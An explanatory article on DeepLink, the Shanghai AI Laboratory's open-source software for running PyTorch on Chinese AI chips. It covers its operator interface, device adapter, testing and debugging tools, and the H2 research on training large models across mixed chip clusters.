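# DeepLink: Shanghai AI Laboratory's software for running AI frameworks on Chinese chips

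## What is DeepLink, and what problem was it built to solve?

DeepLink is an open-source software project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It lets users run AI programs written for the graphics processors of the American company Nvidia on chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei, Cambricon and MetaX. On GitHub, DeepLink's developers call the project a "bridge" between chips and deep-learning frameworks, the libraries people use to write and train neural networks. They want a chipmaker to have to adapt a chip only once to gain access to the frameworks and models. Their larger stated aim is to break the monopoly in computing power and frameworks.

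DeepLink is unrelated to the blockchain-based cloud-gaming project of the same name and to the ordinary term "deep link", which means an address that opens a particular page inside a website or app.

### How a line of PyTorch reaches a chip

Neural networks run mostly on accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. These chips handle the networks' arithmetic, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. Few developers program the chips directly. Most use a framework, today usually PyTorch, an open-source Python library.

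Take the line `torch.softmax(x, dim=-1)`. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and language models use it to decide how much each word in a text should count when they process another. It is an operator: one mathematical step that a framework passes to a chip. For scores x₁, x₂ and so on, with m as the largest of them, the weight of score i is

softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ − m) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ − m).

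Subtracting m does not change the result, but it keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the chip's number format. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become exponentials of 1, 0.368 and 0.135, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The formula defines the result but not how a chip should compute it. A kernel, the chip-specific program that carries out an operator, specifies those steps. PyTorch checks which device holds the data in x and selects the implementation for that device. DeepLink's *训练* ("Training"), the project's guide for developers and chipmakers, includes an example softmax kernel for a Chinese chip. The kernel goes over the scores three times. The first pass finds the largest score. The second computes each exponential, stores it and adds it to a running total, and the third multiplies every stored value by one over that total. The chip runs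 many copies of the kernel at once, each on its own set of scores. Another kernel could divide the work differently and produce the same weights much faster or much more slowly.

Running a kernel also requires a runtime, the software that manages a chip's memory, its queues of tasks (called streams) and its communication with other chips. On Nvidia hardware, a program creates a stream with the function `cudaStreamCreate`, while on the Chinese chip in DeepLink's example it uses `tangStreamCreate`. The two functions do the same job, but software that calls one will not run on a machine that has only the other.

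### Where existing programs depend on CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's programming platform. It includes a dialect of C++ for writing kernels, a runtime, and large libraries of ready-made kernels. Developers wrote most AI software for CUDA first, and that software depends on CUDA at several layers, so replacing the chip alone achieves little.

The most visible layer is the developer's own Python code. PyTorch programs commonly move data to the chip with `.cuda()` or call functions in the `torch.cuda` module. These are mostly names, so an adapter can attach different functions to them, as DeepLink's does.

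PyTorch itself is harder to adapt. Its maintainers provide an official way for outsiders to register a new device and its operators without editing PyTorch's source code, but DeepLink's developers found that this covers only part of the framework. Many features depend on hard-coded checks of the device type, and some older parts support only CUDA and CPUs and cannot be extended. The developers work around this with an extra Python layer that translates a user's calls into something the lower levels can handle. They concede that this layer adds a lot of adaptation code that would otherwise be unnecessary, and they hope to work with PyTorch's maintainers on a better solution.

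Nvidia's kernel libraries sit below the framework. One of them, cuDNN, supplies tuned kernels for common neural-network operators, and a troubleshooting case in the same guide illustrates its effect on speed. Developers had used one release of DeepLink to adapt MobileNet v2, an image-recognition network, and found that it trained very slowly on a machine with eight Nvidia cards. A performance trace showed that convolutions, the network's main operation, were using a generic PyTorch kernel instead of cuDNN. A single line in that release had switched cuDNN off, and the speed returned to normal once the developers deleted it. Even on Nvidia's own hardware, much of the performance comes from the library, so a competing chip needs kernels that are fast as well as correct.

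Training a large model also depends on a communication library, because the many chips involved must constantly exchange intermediate results. Nvidia's library for this is NCCL, and other chipmakers have their own. *H2* (2025), a paper from the laboratory, describes training language models across more than 1,000 chips from several makers. It attributes the poor performance of ordinary training software on such mixed clusters to differences in communication libraries, software stacks, operator implementations and hardware.

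Hand-written kernels are probably the hardest code to port to another chip. To gain speed, developers of large models often merge several operators into one custom kernel, written in CUDA's C++ or in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels. An adapter that redirects PyTorch's standard operators cannot redirect these kernels, because they don't match any standard operator. Someone has to rewrite each kernel for each chip or build a compiler that can translate it.

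### Why many chips make the problem expensive

China has many accelerator makers, none of them dominant, and each has its own runtime, kernel library and communication software. Developers therefore have to repeat this work for each maker's chips.

As a simplified example, suppose three frameworks need to run on seven chips, the number that DeepLink's developers report having connected to DIOPI, the project's standard set of operator definitions. Without a common interface, every framework needs its own adaptation to every chip, which makes 3 × 7 = 21 adaptations. With a shared interface, each framework and each chip connects to it once, which makes 3 + 7 = 10 connections. An eighth chip would require three more adaptations without the shared interface and one with it.

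Each of these adaptations is large, because DIOPI defines more than 300 operators. At 300 operators each, 21 separate adaptations require 6,300 connections between an operator and a chip's software. The shared interface reduces the total to 3,000, with 2,100 on the chips' side and 900 on the frameworks'. The 900 also take less work, because DIOPI's operators correspond closely to PyTorch's own and most connections need little more than a change of name.

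The arithmetic somewhat overstates the benefit because it assumes several frameworks. With PyTorch alone, supporting seven chips takes seven pieces of work without a shared interface and eight with it. PyTorch is the framework that matters most here, so much of DeepLink's practical value has to come from making each adaptation smaller. Its developers write that PyTorch requires every new device to supply a large amount of similar supporting code, and that DeepLink supplies the common part once, so a chipmaker adds only the functions specific to its chip. Chipmakers also share a test suite of more than 11,000 operator cases, so they don't each have to assemble their own.

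Incompatible software stacks also make AI model developers repeat their work for each platform, according to 经济参考网's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》* (2026), a news report on a white paper by the DeepLink team. The separate stacks are not going away, although some chipmakers have made theirs easier to adapt to by opening the source code. In 2026 Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, did this with SAIL, the software for its Zhenwu chips. The Next Web's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* reports that T-Head promises developers can adapt SAIL to mainstream frameworks in under seven days, and that Huawei and the GPU maker Moore Threads have made similar moves, while CUDA still dominates.

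For a long time Chinese developers could avoid this by buying Nvidia's chips. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of the most capable AI accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of equipment for making advanced chips. Many buyers then needed domestic accelerators and software for them.

The limits on manufacturing have also pushed Chinese designers towards unusual architectures, which adds to the variety. In July 2026 Wei Shaojun, the founder of the chip company Dongfang Suanxin, presented an accelerator made on an older 14-nanometre process that performs 520 trillion operations per second. Wei said the design was a response to the geopolitical obstacles Chinese companies face in getting access to advanced manufacturing (崔, 2026, *每秒520万亿次浮点运算 我国自研AI芯片取得架构突破*). The chip has its own complete software toolchain.

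### The laboratory and the project's history

Shine's *Shanghai's AI ecosystem gets a boost* (September 2022) describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as a city-level research organisation and reports the launch of its open-source platform, OpenXLab. The laboratory also trains large models. In February 2026 it released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific problems with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), of which about 22 billion are active at a time, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). Training models of this size takes many accelerators, so DeepLink addresses a problem that is partly the laboratory's own.

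The start of the project is hard to date. The earliest trace is a sample log in DeepLink's guide, which shows a DIOPI operator passing its test on 29 September 2022, so work had begun before the US rules of the following month. Two pieces of the project's code have copyright notices from 2023: OpenComputeLab's *DIOPI C API* (2023), under what looks like an earlier name for the same group, and DeepLink's *conformance.diopi_functions 源代码* (2023).

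Dou (2024), in *WAIC Hands Top Awards to Shanghai AI Lab's DeepLink, Four Other Projects*, an article for the business news service Yicai, wrote that DeepLink launched in April 2024. The software and its name are both older, so this can at most be the date of a public launch or a particular release.

The same article reported that on 4 July 2024 DeepLink won a Super AI Leader award, the highest honour at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The conference gave five of these awards from a field of more than 200 projects. The other winners included a power-grid model from China Southern Power Grid and an energy-management system from the French company Schneider Electric.

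DeepLink 2.0 followed within months, by 12 December 2024 at the latest. DeepLink's GitHub page described it by February 2025, and the developers had last edited the repository behind that text on the December date. Version 1.0 had covered frameworks and the interface beneath them. Version 2.0 added higher-level software for training models across many chips and for fine-tuning and serving them, as well as a lower-level compiler for Triton kernels. It also took up the problem of connecting chips from different makers, so that a cluster would not have to use only one powerful type of chip. By then the team was working with more than ten hardware companies.

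In 2026 the laboratory began using the name for more than an adapter. In March it presented a system for running one trained model on a mix of chips (DigiTimes, *China's DeepLink unifies heterogeneous chips to boost AI computing power*). On 29 March, *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台 破解科研算力孤岛难题* (程 and 董, 2026) reported the launch of a DeepLink computing platform that links supercomputing centres with AI computing centres.

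### The components

Seven components make up most of the software, all listed in the menu of DeepLink's *代码可用的所有模块*, a page of the version 0.3.0 documentation. DIOPI and DIPU are the original core. The dates given for the other components are when they first appear on the project's pages, so some may be older.

| Component | What it does | Place in the project |
|---|---|---|
| DIOPI | Defines a standard set of operators between frameworks and chips | Original core; tests ran in September 2022 |
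| DIPU | Presents each chip to PyTorch and sends operators to DIOPI | Original core |
| DICP | Connects PyTorch's compiler to chipmakers' own compilers | Early addition, in the same code repository as DIPU |
| ditorch | Gives one PyTorch interface over DIPU or a chipmaker's own adapter | Later; in use by August 2024 |
| dlinfer | Runs trained models on different chips | Later; public by February 2025 |
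| DLCompiler | Compiles Triton kernels for specialised AI chips | Later; public by December 2025 |
| DLSlime | Moves data between different kinds of hardware | Later; public by December 2025 |

The team has shifted its attention towards the projects in the lower half of this table. In late December 2025, the ten most recently updated of its 67 public GitHub repositories included dlinfer, DLCompiler and DLSlime, but not DIOPI or the repository that holds DIPU and DICP.

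## How do DIOPI and DIPU make PyTorch run on a different chip?

After installing DIOPI and DIPU, a user adds `import torch_dipu` to a program and otherwise writes PyTorch as usual. DIPU presents the chip to PyTorch as an ordinary device and passes most operators to the chipmaker's implementation of DIOPI.

### DIOPI's four parts

The `proto` part contains only declarations, which give each function's name and arguments. DeepLink's interface reference declares ReLU, an operator that replaces negative numbers with zero, as `diopiRelu(ctx, out, input)`. `input` is the tensor (array of numbers) to process, and `out` is the tensor that receives the result. The context, `ctx`, specifies which stream the operator uses. The chipmaker decides how to implement `diopiRelu`.

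An operator also needs information that only the framework has, such as a tensor's shape and memory address. The operator's code gets it by calling runtime functions that `proto` declares and the framework implements. The chipmaker's code therefore doesn't have to refer to PyTorch.

That code goes into `impl`, which has a folder for each maker. For each operator, a maker can wrap a function from its existing library or write a new kernel. A script compiles the folder into a single library file, `libdiopi_impl.so`.

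The `adaptor` converts data that a chip cannot handle directly. The chip's maker lists the unsupported number types and their replacements in a configuration file, and the build generates the conversion code. For example, a chip without 64-bit integers could use 32-bit ones, as long as no value exceeds about 2.1 billion. The adaptor can also rearrange a tensor's elements in memory for chips that expect them in a different order.

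The remaining part, `diopi_test`, checks a chip maker's operators. It has more than 11,000 test cases, and DIOPI has more than 300 operators. Dou had already reported both totals in July 2024.

### Nvidia's results as the answer key

The tests compare a new chip's results with those of an Nvidia GPU. On a machine with an Nvidia card and PyTorch 2.0, a developer runs a script that generates inputs, applies each operator and saves the inputs and outputs. The developer then copies the files to a machine with the new chip and runs the same inputs through the chipmaker's library. The second machine needs no framework, because `diopi_test` supplies the runtime functions.

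DeepLink's developers based some test cases on real models by recording the tensor shapes, number types and other settings that operators received while more than 40 models were training. These cases are more likely than invented ones to catch errors that users would encounter.

An operator is therefore correct by DIOPI's standard if its output closely matches PyTorch's on Nvidia hardware. This standard makes sense for running models developed on Nvidia hardware, but producing the reference data still requires an Nvidia card. A chip maker can also set the test suite to skip cases or number types that its chip doesn't support, so two chips that both pass may not have passed the same tests.

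### How DIPU presents the chip to PyTorch

PyTorch manages a device's memory and streams through an internal interface called c10. DIPU implements c10 once for all chips, with its own classes for allocating memory, managing streams and communicating between chips. These classes call a much smaller set of device functions, and the chip maker writes only those. In DeepLink's example, the function that creates a stream does little more than call the chip's `tangStreamCreate`.

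PyTorch also needs a way to recognise the new device. Every tensor carries a key for the type of device that holds it, and PyTorch uses the key to look up the implementation of an operator for that device. Adding a key means changing PyTorch's source code, so DIPU uses PrivateUse1, a spare key that PyTorch reserves for outside developers. DeepLink's developers had not approached PyTorch's maintainers about an official key, but they were considering a move to XPU, an existing key that PyTorch's main code supports better.

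Finally, DIPU replaces functions in the `torch.cuda` module with its own functions of the same names, so an existing program can keep its CUDA-style calls. For example, `x.cuda()` now moves x to the Chinese chip. Users who prefer to name the device explicitly can turn off the replacement with a setting.

### Following x + x to the chip

A log in DeepLink's *Quick Start*, a guide to connecting new hardware, shows this machinery at work on a small addition. The program creates a tensor of 3 × 4 random numbers, moves it to the chip with `.cuda()` and computes `y = x + x`. The addition then takes these steps:

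1. Python turns the plus sign into a call to PyTorch's addition operator.
2. PyTorch finds the key PrivateUse1 on x and looks up `add.out` under that key. This is the version of addition that writes its result into a tensor prepared in advance.
3. The lookup leads to a DIPU function, `dipu_add_out`. DIPU handles memory allocation itself, so y already has space for its 12 numbers.
4. `dipu_add_out` calls `diopiAdd` in the maker's library.
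5. `diopiAdd` gets the shapes, memory addresses and stream through the runtime functions, and places a kernel on the stream.
6. The chip runs the kernel and writes the 12 sums into y, which stays in the chip's memory.

For `x + 3`, the log shows a further step to `diopiAddScalar`, a separate DIOPI function for adding a single number to a tensor.

DIPU handles some operators itself, without calling DIOPI. Transposing a matrix, for instance, usually changes only the description of how to read existing memory.

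Larger operators can take more than one route. A linear layer, a basic building block of neural networks, multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a bias b:

Linear(x) = xWᵀ + b.

On CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch breaks Linear into smaller operators, `addmm` (a matrix multiplication with an addition) or `mm` (the multiplication alone). DIPU instead registers Linear as a single operator and sends it to `diopiLinear`, so a chipmaker can supply one kernel tuned for the whole operation. Linear still works if the chipmaker has implemented `mm` but not `diopiLinear`, so chipmakers can start with the basic operators and later add the larger ones where speed matters most.

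### What a chipmaker has to write

DeepLink's guide walks through the process for an example chip that it calls DROPLET. The maker writes:

- an operator library that implements DIOPI's declarations, which is by far the largest item
- a file of device functions for memory, streams and events (markers that show when a task has finished), with a header that defines the chip's data types for them
- a second file of communication functions, if the chip is to train models together with others
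- optionally, a random-number generator for the chip
- an entry in DIPU's list of device types, and build settings that point to the maker's files.

The guide recommends running a small addition test as soon as DIPU compiles. If it passes, the device functions are basically working.

Before merging any change to DIPU, the developers run tests on every supported device. They use PyTorch's own test cases, with tolerances and exceptions set for each chip. They also use simpler handwritten tests that mainly check whether an operator runs at all. In addition, they train a model on a trusted device, such as a CPU or an Nvidia GPU, save the values at every layer, and compare them with the values from the chip under test.

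### Finding a faulty operator

When an operator gives wrong results, training often continues without crashing, but the training loss, a measure of the model's error, stops falling as it should. Any of hundreds of operators could be the cause. In the experience of DeepLink's developers, it is usually a bug in a chipmaker's DIOPI code, and a common one involves tensors whose numbers are not stored in reading order.

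Transposing a matrix produces such a tensor. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the chip stores it as 1 2 3 4 5 6. Its transpose has the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but PyTorch doesn't move the stored numbers. It only records that the numbers in each row are now three places apart in storage. A kernel that ignores this record reads the rows as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), but still passes every test that uses ordinary tensors.

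If DIOPI's and DIPU's own tests find nothing, the developer can recompile DIPU with automatic comparison switched on. DIPU then runs each operator on the CPU as well and logs whether the two results are close enough. Exact equality would be too strict, because chips round numbers and add them up in different orders. PyTorch's usual closeness test accepts a chip's result a against a reference b if

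|a − b| ≤ α + ρ|b|,

where α is a fixed tolerance and ρ a relative one. DIPU also checks that the operator has not accidentally changed its inputs.

The comparison leaves out operators that generate random numbers, since their results always differ, and the backward passes of convolution, dropout and cross-entropy loss. The backward pass computes how each parameter should change, so an error there can ruin training even when the forward results look correct.

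In these cases the developer can move suspected operators to the CPU one at a time. For example, setting `DIPU_FORCE_FALLBACK_OPS_LIST=conv2d` makes every convolution run there. If the loss returns to normal, the chip's convolution has a bug. If not, the developer adds more operators to the list until the loss recovers. Fallback can also keep a program running when one of the chip's operators is faulty, but the program runs more slowly because data must move to the CPU and back.

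### Compiling several operators together with DICP

DIPU uses PyTorch's eager mode, which runs operators one at a time. If a program multiplies two matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU, the chip may write each intermediate result to memory and read it back for the next step. A compiler that processes all three operators together can often merge them and avoid many of those reads and writes.

PyTorch 2 introduced such a route with `torch.compile`, which records a program's operators as a graph and passes it to a compiler. DICP connects this route to chipmakers' existing compilers. It translates each PyTorch operator into one or more operators that the chipmaker's compiler supports, and works out the shape and number type of every intermediate result. It then merges small operators, adjusts data formats to suit the chip and generates code, which the chipmaker's compiler turns into an executable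 program.

A user selects the chip with an argument such as `backend='ascendgraph'`. The documentation describes two working backends, one for Huawei's Ascend chips and one for the T20 from the Shanghai company Enflame. Its examples run the language model LLaMA-7B on a Huawei 910 and train ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on the T20. DeepLink's developers present speed as DICP's main advantage but give no timings with these examples.

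DICP saves chipmakers less work than DIPU does. All chips share the code that receives graphs from PyTorch, but each chipmaker still needs its own operator translations and code generator. DICP also relies on DIPU to manage the device, although users can switch DIOPI off with a setting.

### ditorch makes DIPU optional

Several chipmakers have written their own PyTorch adapters, so DIPU duplicates existing work for those chips. According to *H2*, the training layer ditorch uses the chipmaker's adapter if there is one and DIPU otherwise. The user adds `import ditorch` after `import torch` and can write the same program for every chip.

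Huawei's adapter, TorchNPU, is an example. In DeepLink's sample logs, ditorch runs on top of it on a Huawei 910B. An addition on that chip reaches Huawei's kernels through TorchNPU without needing DIPU, and probably doesn't pass through DIOPI either, since DIPU is what calls `diopiAdd`. DeepLink connects PyTorch to the chip when DIPU is used, but when the chip maker's adapter does that, DeepLink provides a common interface and tools for checking that the chip behaves as expected.

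Those tools extend the ones in DIPU. With a few lines of Python, a developer can record the real inputs and outputs of operators during training, time the operators, compare their results with the CPU's, or move them to the CPU. The developer can later replay one recorded operator without rerunning the whole model.

The logged comparisons also need interpretation. On the Huawei chip, the tool flagged a linear layer whose largest difference from the CPU was 0.0039. This may be ordinary rounding, because the layer used bfloat16, a compact number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart. The tool also flagged a norm (the square root of a sum of squares) over 16.8 million numbers, which differed by 1,473.75. That difference is harder to dismiss without knowing how large the norm was. The tool skipped Huawei's fused attention kernel. Attention is central to language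 models, so developers need another way to check that kernel, such as comparing the loss of a whole training run with that of the same run on an Nvidia GPU.

### Frameworks other than PyTorch

The laboratory designed DIOPI for several frameworks, but PyTorch is the only one with a documented connection to it. DIPU, DICP and ditorch all serve PyTorch. DeepLink's GitHub page also lists InternEvo, XTuner and LMDeploy as supported, but these tools for training, fine-tuning and serving models run on top of PyTorch.

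The hope of serving many frameworks predates DIOPI's first dated test. In a June 2022 speech, the Chinese AI company SenseTime presented its own standard operator interface with a test suite, very similar in design to DIOPI's. SenseCore's *Review of Forum Outcomes|Algorithm Framework* (2022), SenseTime's summary of the speech, lists TensorFlow, PyTorch, MindSpore and the company's own SenseParrots among the frameworks that chipmakers had to support. It describes adapting many frameworks to many chips as the goal, but does not report that any of the four had been connected.

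DIOPI's design doesn't rule out a second framework. The test suite already calls the operators without PyTorch, so the interface works independently. But until someone connects another framework, the saving from sharing one operator library among several remains theoretical.

### An old version of PyTorch and quiet repositories

According to its instructions, DIPU needs a particular build of PyTorch 2.0, which the user must compile from source. The recommended setup is a specific revision of the code and the GCC 7.5 compiler. Huawei's adapter, TorchNPU, works with a much newer version of PyTorch, and its installation example uses 2.12.0.

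DIPU uses an older version of PyTorch, whose maintainers have since worked on the hard-coded device checks that force DIPU to carry extra adaptation code. PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025) lists improvements since version 2.1 to PrivateUse1, to the ways outsiders can extend core components, and to modules that previously assumed a particular device. Some of DIPU's workarounds may be unnecessary on a newer PyTorch, but its users cannot benefit until someone updates DIPU.

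There is little sign that anyone is doing so. In early 2025, the ten most recently updated repositories on DeepLink's GitHub page had last changed between 9 December 2024 and 20 February 2025. Neither DIOPI nor the main repository for DIPU and DICP was among them, so both had gone at least ten weeks without a change. Some work had continued, with changes to a development copy of the DIPU repository on 27 January and to ditorch on 7 January. By 23 December 2025 those two had also dropped out of the top ten, but this shows only that they had not changed since the start of that month.

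Work on ditorch continued for at least part of 2025. DeepLink's table of models that run on it includes Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The table lists support for the largest Qwen3 model and for DeepSeek V3 as in development. DIOPI and DIPU look dormant, or at best lightly maintained.

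## Which chips does DeepLink support, and how well do they work together?

Support varies by component. The training layer, ditorch, has the longest list of supported chips, covering Nvidia's GPUs and chips from seven Chinese makers. The README for dlinfer, the layer for running trained models, lists three Chinese makers, followed by "etc."

| Component | Chips listed | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
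| ditorch | Nvidia GPUs, Huawei A2 and A3, MetaX C500, T-Head PPU 810, Iluvatar BI-V150, Biren BR106, Cambricon MLU370, Hygon K100_AI | April 2025 or later |
| DIOPI | "7 chips", without names | Undated, in the same guide |
| DICP | Huawei Ascend, Enflame T20 | Undated, in the same guide |
| dlinfer | Huawei, MetaX, Cambricon and others | Undated; the project was public by February 2025 |

The ditorch table in DeepLink's training guide also marks model support with ticks. Llama 2 and 3, InternLM2, InternVL 1.5 and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters each have eight ticks across nine chip columns. Either one chip lacks support or two columns share a tick, so the table doesn't show that all nine chips work with these models. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, the two models still in development, have only one tick each. The ticks don't indicate speed.

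Some programs also run on chips outside the table. In February 2026, 环球网's *MinerU全面深度适配主流国产算力,10余家国产AI芯片在列* reported that the document-reading tool MinerU had added support for chips from more than ten makers, including Moore Threads and Kunlunxin.

### Does training give the same results on each chip?

Most of the evidence on how well the chips perform comes from *H2*, the laboratory's 2025 paper on mixed training. It calls its four chips A, B, C and D, so readers cannot match the results to the products in the table.

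Before mixing the chips, the researchers tested each type against an Nvidia A100. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the same data for 300 steps and compared the training loss at every step. Their measure was the mean relative error,

MRE = (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the loss on the A100 at step i, ŷᵢ is the loss on the other chip, and n is 300. The errors were 0.391% for chip A, 0.477% for B, 0.584% for C and 1.215% for D. All four were below the researchers' limit of 1.5%. At a loss of 3.00, chip D's average error would be a difference of about 0.04.

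This is good evidence that none of the chips had a serious operator bug affecting this model, but weaker evidence about a full training run, which the researchers say often takes millions of steps. They don't report how much two A100 runs would differ, which would have been a natural reference point for the 1.5% limit. They also give no loss figures for the mixed clusters, only speeds.

### Three ways to divide the work

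A model with 100 billion parameters is too large for one chip, so developers combine several ways of dividing the work.

With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of a batch, the text that the model trains on between parameter updates. The groups then average their gradients, which determine how each parameter changes, so that the copies stay identical.

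Tensor parallelism divides the large matrices inside each layer. Each chip computes part of the result, and an operation called all-reduce then adds the parts together. A standard language model needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass alone, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links are fastest.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into stages, each run by a group of chips. One stage might hold layers 1 to 8 and pass its results to the next, which holds layers 9 to 14. To keep all stages busy, the software splits the batch into micro-batches, so that the first stage can start on one micro-batch while the second stage processes the previous one.

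Earlier systems for mixed clusters mostly combined different generations of Nvidia chips, which share CUDA and NCCL. A fast all-reduce across chips from different makers would take a lot of engineering for every new combination. A pipeline only requires one chip to send data to another, and much of that can happen while the chips are computing. HeteroPP, the training method in H2, therefore uses a single chip type within each pipeline stage and changes type only between stages.

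### Why chips with more memory go first

Each pipeline stage must keep the intermediate results of its forward pass, called activations, until the backward pass needs them. The first stage waits longest. In a three-stage pipeline, it typically holds activations for three micro-batches at once, while the last stage can start the backward pass immediately and holds only one. HeteroPP therefore puts the chips with the most memory at the front.

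A chip that still runs out of memory can use recomputation, which discards activations and computes them again later. Repeating the forward pass adds roughly a third to the arithmetic if the backward pass takes twice as long.

HeteroPP can give stages different numbers of layers and set recomputation separately for each stage. In the paper's small example, 16 chips of one type and four of another share an 18-layer model. The first stage holds eight layers on eight chips and uses recomputation. The second holds six layers on another eight chips, without recomputation. The remaining four chips hold the last four layers.

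A program called HeteroAuto chooses these settings. It first measures how quickly each chip type processes a layer, then estimates the time per batch as

T = maxᵢ [b·Cᵢ + Uᵢ + α·Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cⱼ].

Here b is the number of micro-batches, Cᵢ is the time stage i needs to process one micro-batch, and Uᵢ is the time stage i needs to update its parameters. The last term accounts for waiting while the pipeline fills and empties. For the schedule in these experiments, α is 1.

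If three stages each take two seconds per micro-batch, a batch of eight micro-batches takes 8 × 2 + 4 = 20 seconds, ignoring updates. If the stages instead take one, two and three seconds, the total work is the same, but the slowest stage raises the time to 8 × 3 + 3 = 27 seconds. Balancing the stages matters a great deal when one chip is several times faster than another.

HeteroAuto took 0.62 seconds to find a plan for 768 chips of three types, and 12.29 seconds for 1,408 chips of two types. The paper reports that Metis, an older search program, took 600 seconds for 64 chips of two types, but the researchers did not run the two programs on the same task. HeteroAuto saves time by considering fewer options, such as by initially giving all stages with the same chip type the same number of layers.

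### How DiComm moves data between chips

DiComm, H2's communication library, can send data between chips in two ways. The slower way copies it from the sending chip to its server's main memory, sends it over the network to the other server's memory, and copies it to the receiving chip. This works with almost any hardware.

The faster route uses remote direct memory access (RDMA). Each chip registers part of its memory with a network card, and the cards then read and write that memory directly, bypassing the CPU and main memory. Average latency was 9.94 times lower than with the slower route over ordinary TCP networking, ranging from 1.79 to 16 times lower depending on message size. The two routes also use different network protocols, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of bypassing the CPU.

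The choice of network card also affects transfer speed. When eight chips sent data at once from a chip A server to a chip B server, using the card closest to each chip raised the rate from 5.51 to 9.56 gigabytes per second per chip.

Neighbouring stages may also split their matrices differently, for example with one stage using four chips and the other two. DiComm has the sending chips transmit separate pieces, which the receiving chips assemble over their server's internal links, rather than sending every receiver a complete copy.

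### Training a 100-billion-parameter model

The main experiments used a 96-layer model with 100 billion parameters. As a baseline, the researchers trained it on 256 chips of each type separately, with batches of two million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words).

| Chip | Peak speed relative to A100 | Memory | Measure to save memory | Tokens per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1× | 96 GB | None | 136.9 |
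| B | 0.5–1× | 64 GB | Recomputation | 143.7 |
| C | Below 0.5× | 32 GB | Recomputation | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2× | 32 GB | Moving data to CPU memory | 99.5 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed but came third, because it had too little memory and spent too much time on communication.

The researchers then combined 256 chips of each type into one cluster and compared its throughput with the total throughput of the separate clusters. The last column below converts their percentages into speeds.

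| Mixed cluster | Batch | Throughput relative to the sum | Tokens per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (768 chips) | 6 million tokens | 109.03% | 119 |
| A, B and C (768 chips) | 2 million tokens | 89.56% | 98 |
| All four (1,024 chips) | 8 million tokens | 104.29% | 111 |
| All four (1,024 chips) | 2 million tokens | 77.45% | 83 |

The baselines for all four types average (136.9 + 143.7 + 46.2 + 99.5) / 4 = 106.6 tokens per chip per second. Multiplying this average by 1.0429 gives about 111, and by 0.7745 about 83.

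Batch size matters this much because filling and emptying the pipeline takes the same time however small the batch is. In the three-stage example above, waiting takes up four of the 20 seconds, or 20%. With 32 micro-batches instead of eight, it still takes four seconds, but out of 68, or 6%. In the experiment, a batch of eight million tokens gave each of the 1,024 chips about as much work as it had in the separate clusters, while a batch of two million gave it only a quarter as much.

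Developers can't always choose the larger batch, because batch size affects how a model learns, and beyond some point adding more text to each batch does little to improve each update. The speedup is better than linear at only some of the batch sizes tested, although the abstract describes it as consistently so.

### How a mixture can beat the sum of its parts

A result above 100% is possible because the separate clusters don't use their chips fully. Chip B is fast but short of memory, so on its own it spends time on recomputation. Chip A has memory to spare, so in a mixed pipeline it can take the early stages, which need the most memory, and B can run later ones without recomputation.

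The benefit of mixing chips depends on which ones are combined. At the larger batch sizes, adding 256 D chips to the three-type cluster raised total throughput from about 91,200 to 113,800 tokens per second. Each added chip therefore contributed about 88 tokens per second, less than the 99.5 that D achieved alone. With the batch fixed at two million tokens, each added D chip contributed only about 37 tokens per second.

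If 1,024 of chip B, the best of the four types, each kept up their baseline speed of 143.7 tokens per second, they would be about 29% faster than the four-type mixture, and roughly 790 of them would match it. Mixing makes practical sense for an organisation that already owns several kinds of chip or can't buy enough of the best one.

The paper's highest reported gain over the baseline is 16.37%. None of the results in the table is that high, so it must come from the larger clusters, which combined 384 of chip A with 1,024 or 2,048 of chip B. The gain implies about 165 tokens per chip per second, which is faster than either chip in its 256-chip baseline. That supports the idea that A and B complement each other, but the researchers don't report results for a cluster of similar size with only one type of chip. Using more than 1,400 B chips alone might also allow a better way to divide the model.

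### Which parts of H2 matter most

The researchers repeated one experiment with individual features removed. It used 384 of chip A and 1,024 of chip B, with a batch of four million tokens. Replacing HeteroPP's uneven division of the model with a uniform one increased the time per batch by 26.4%. Using TCP through the CPU instead of direct transfers added 10.1%. Removing the method for passing results between differently divided stages added 4.8%, and removing the finer overlap of communication with computation added 1.8%.

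So dividing the work well mattered more than fast communication, even though DiComm cut latency almost tenfold. Large models give the chips enough arithmetic to keep them busy during much of the time that data is in transit. The uneven division helped even though the two chips here were fairly similar, and it would probably help more in a cluster with chip C, which is about a third as fast as B.

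### Running one model on several kinds of chip

For serving programs such as LMDeploy, dlinfer defines larger operators than DIOPI does, so that each can match one of a chipmaker's fused kernels. It can also pass a whole graph of operators to the chipmaker's compiler. This makes a model portable across chips, but using different chips together to answer the same request requires additional software.

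Combining different chips can be useful because one may be better at processing prompts and another at generating answers. A language model first processes the entire prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Prefill speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, and decode speed on how fast it reads its memory. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chips from five unnamed makers against a server with eight Nvidia H100s. One chip reached 81% of the H100 system's throughput in prefill but 210% in decode. An operator with both could use the H100s for prefill and the other chip for decode.

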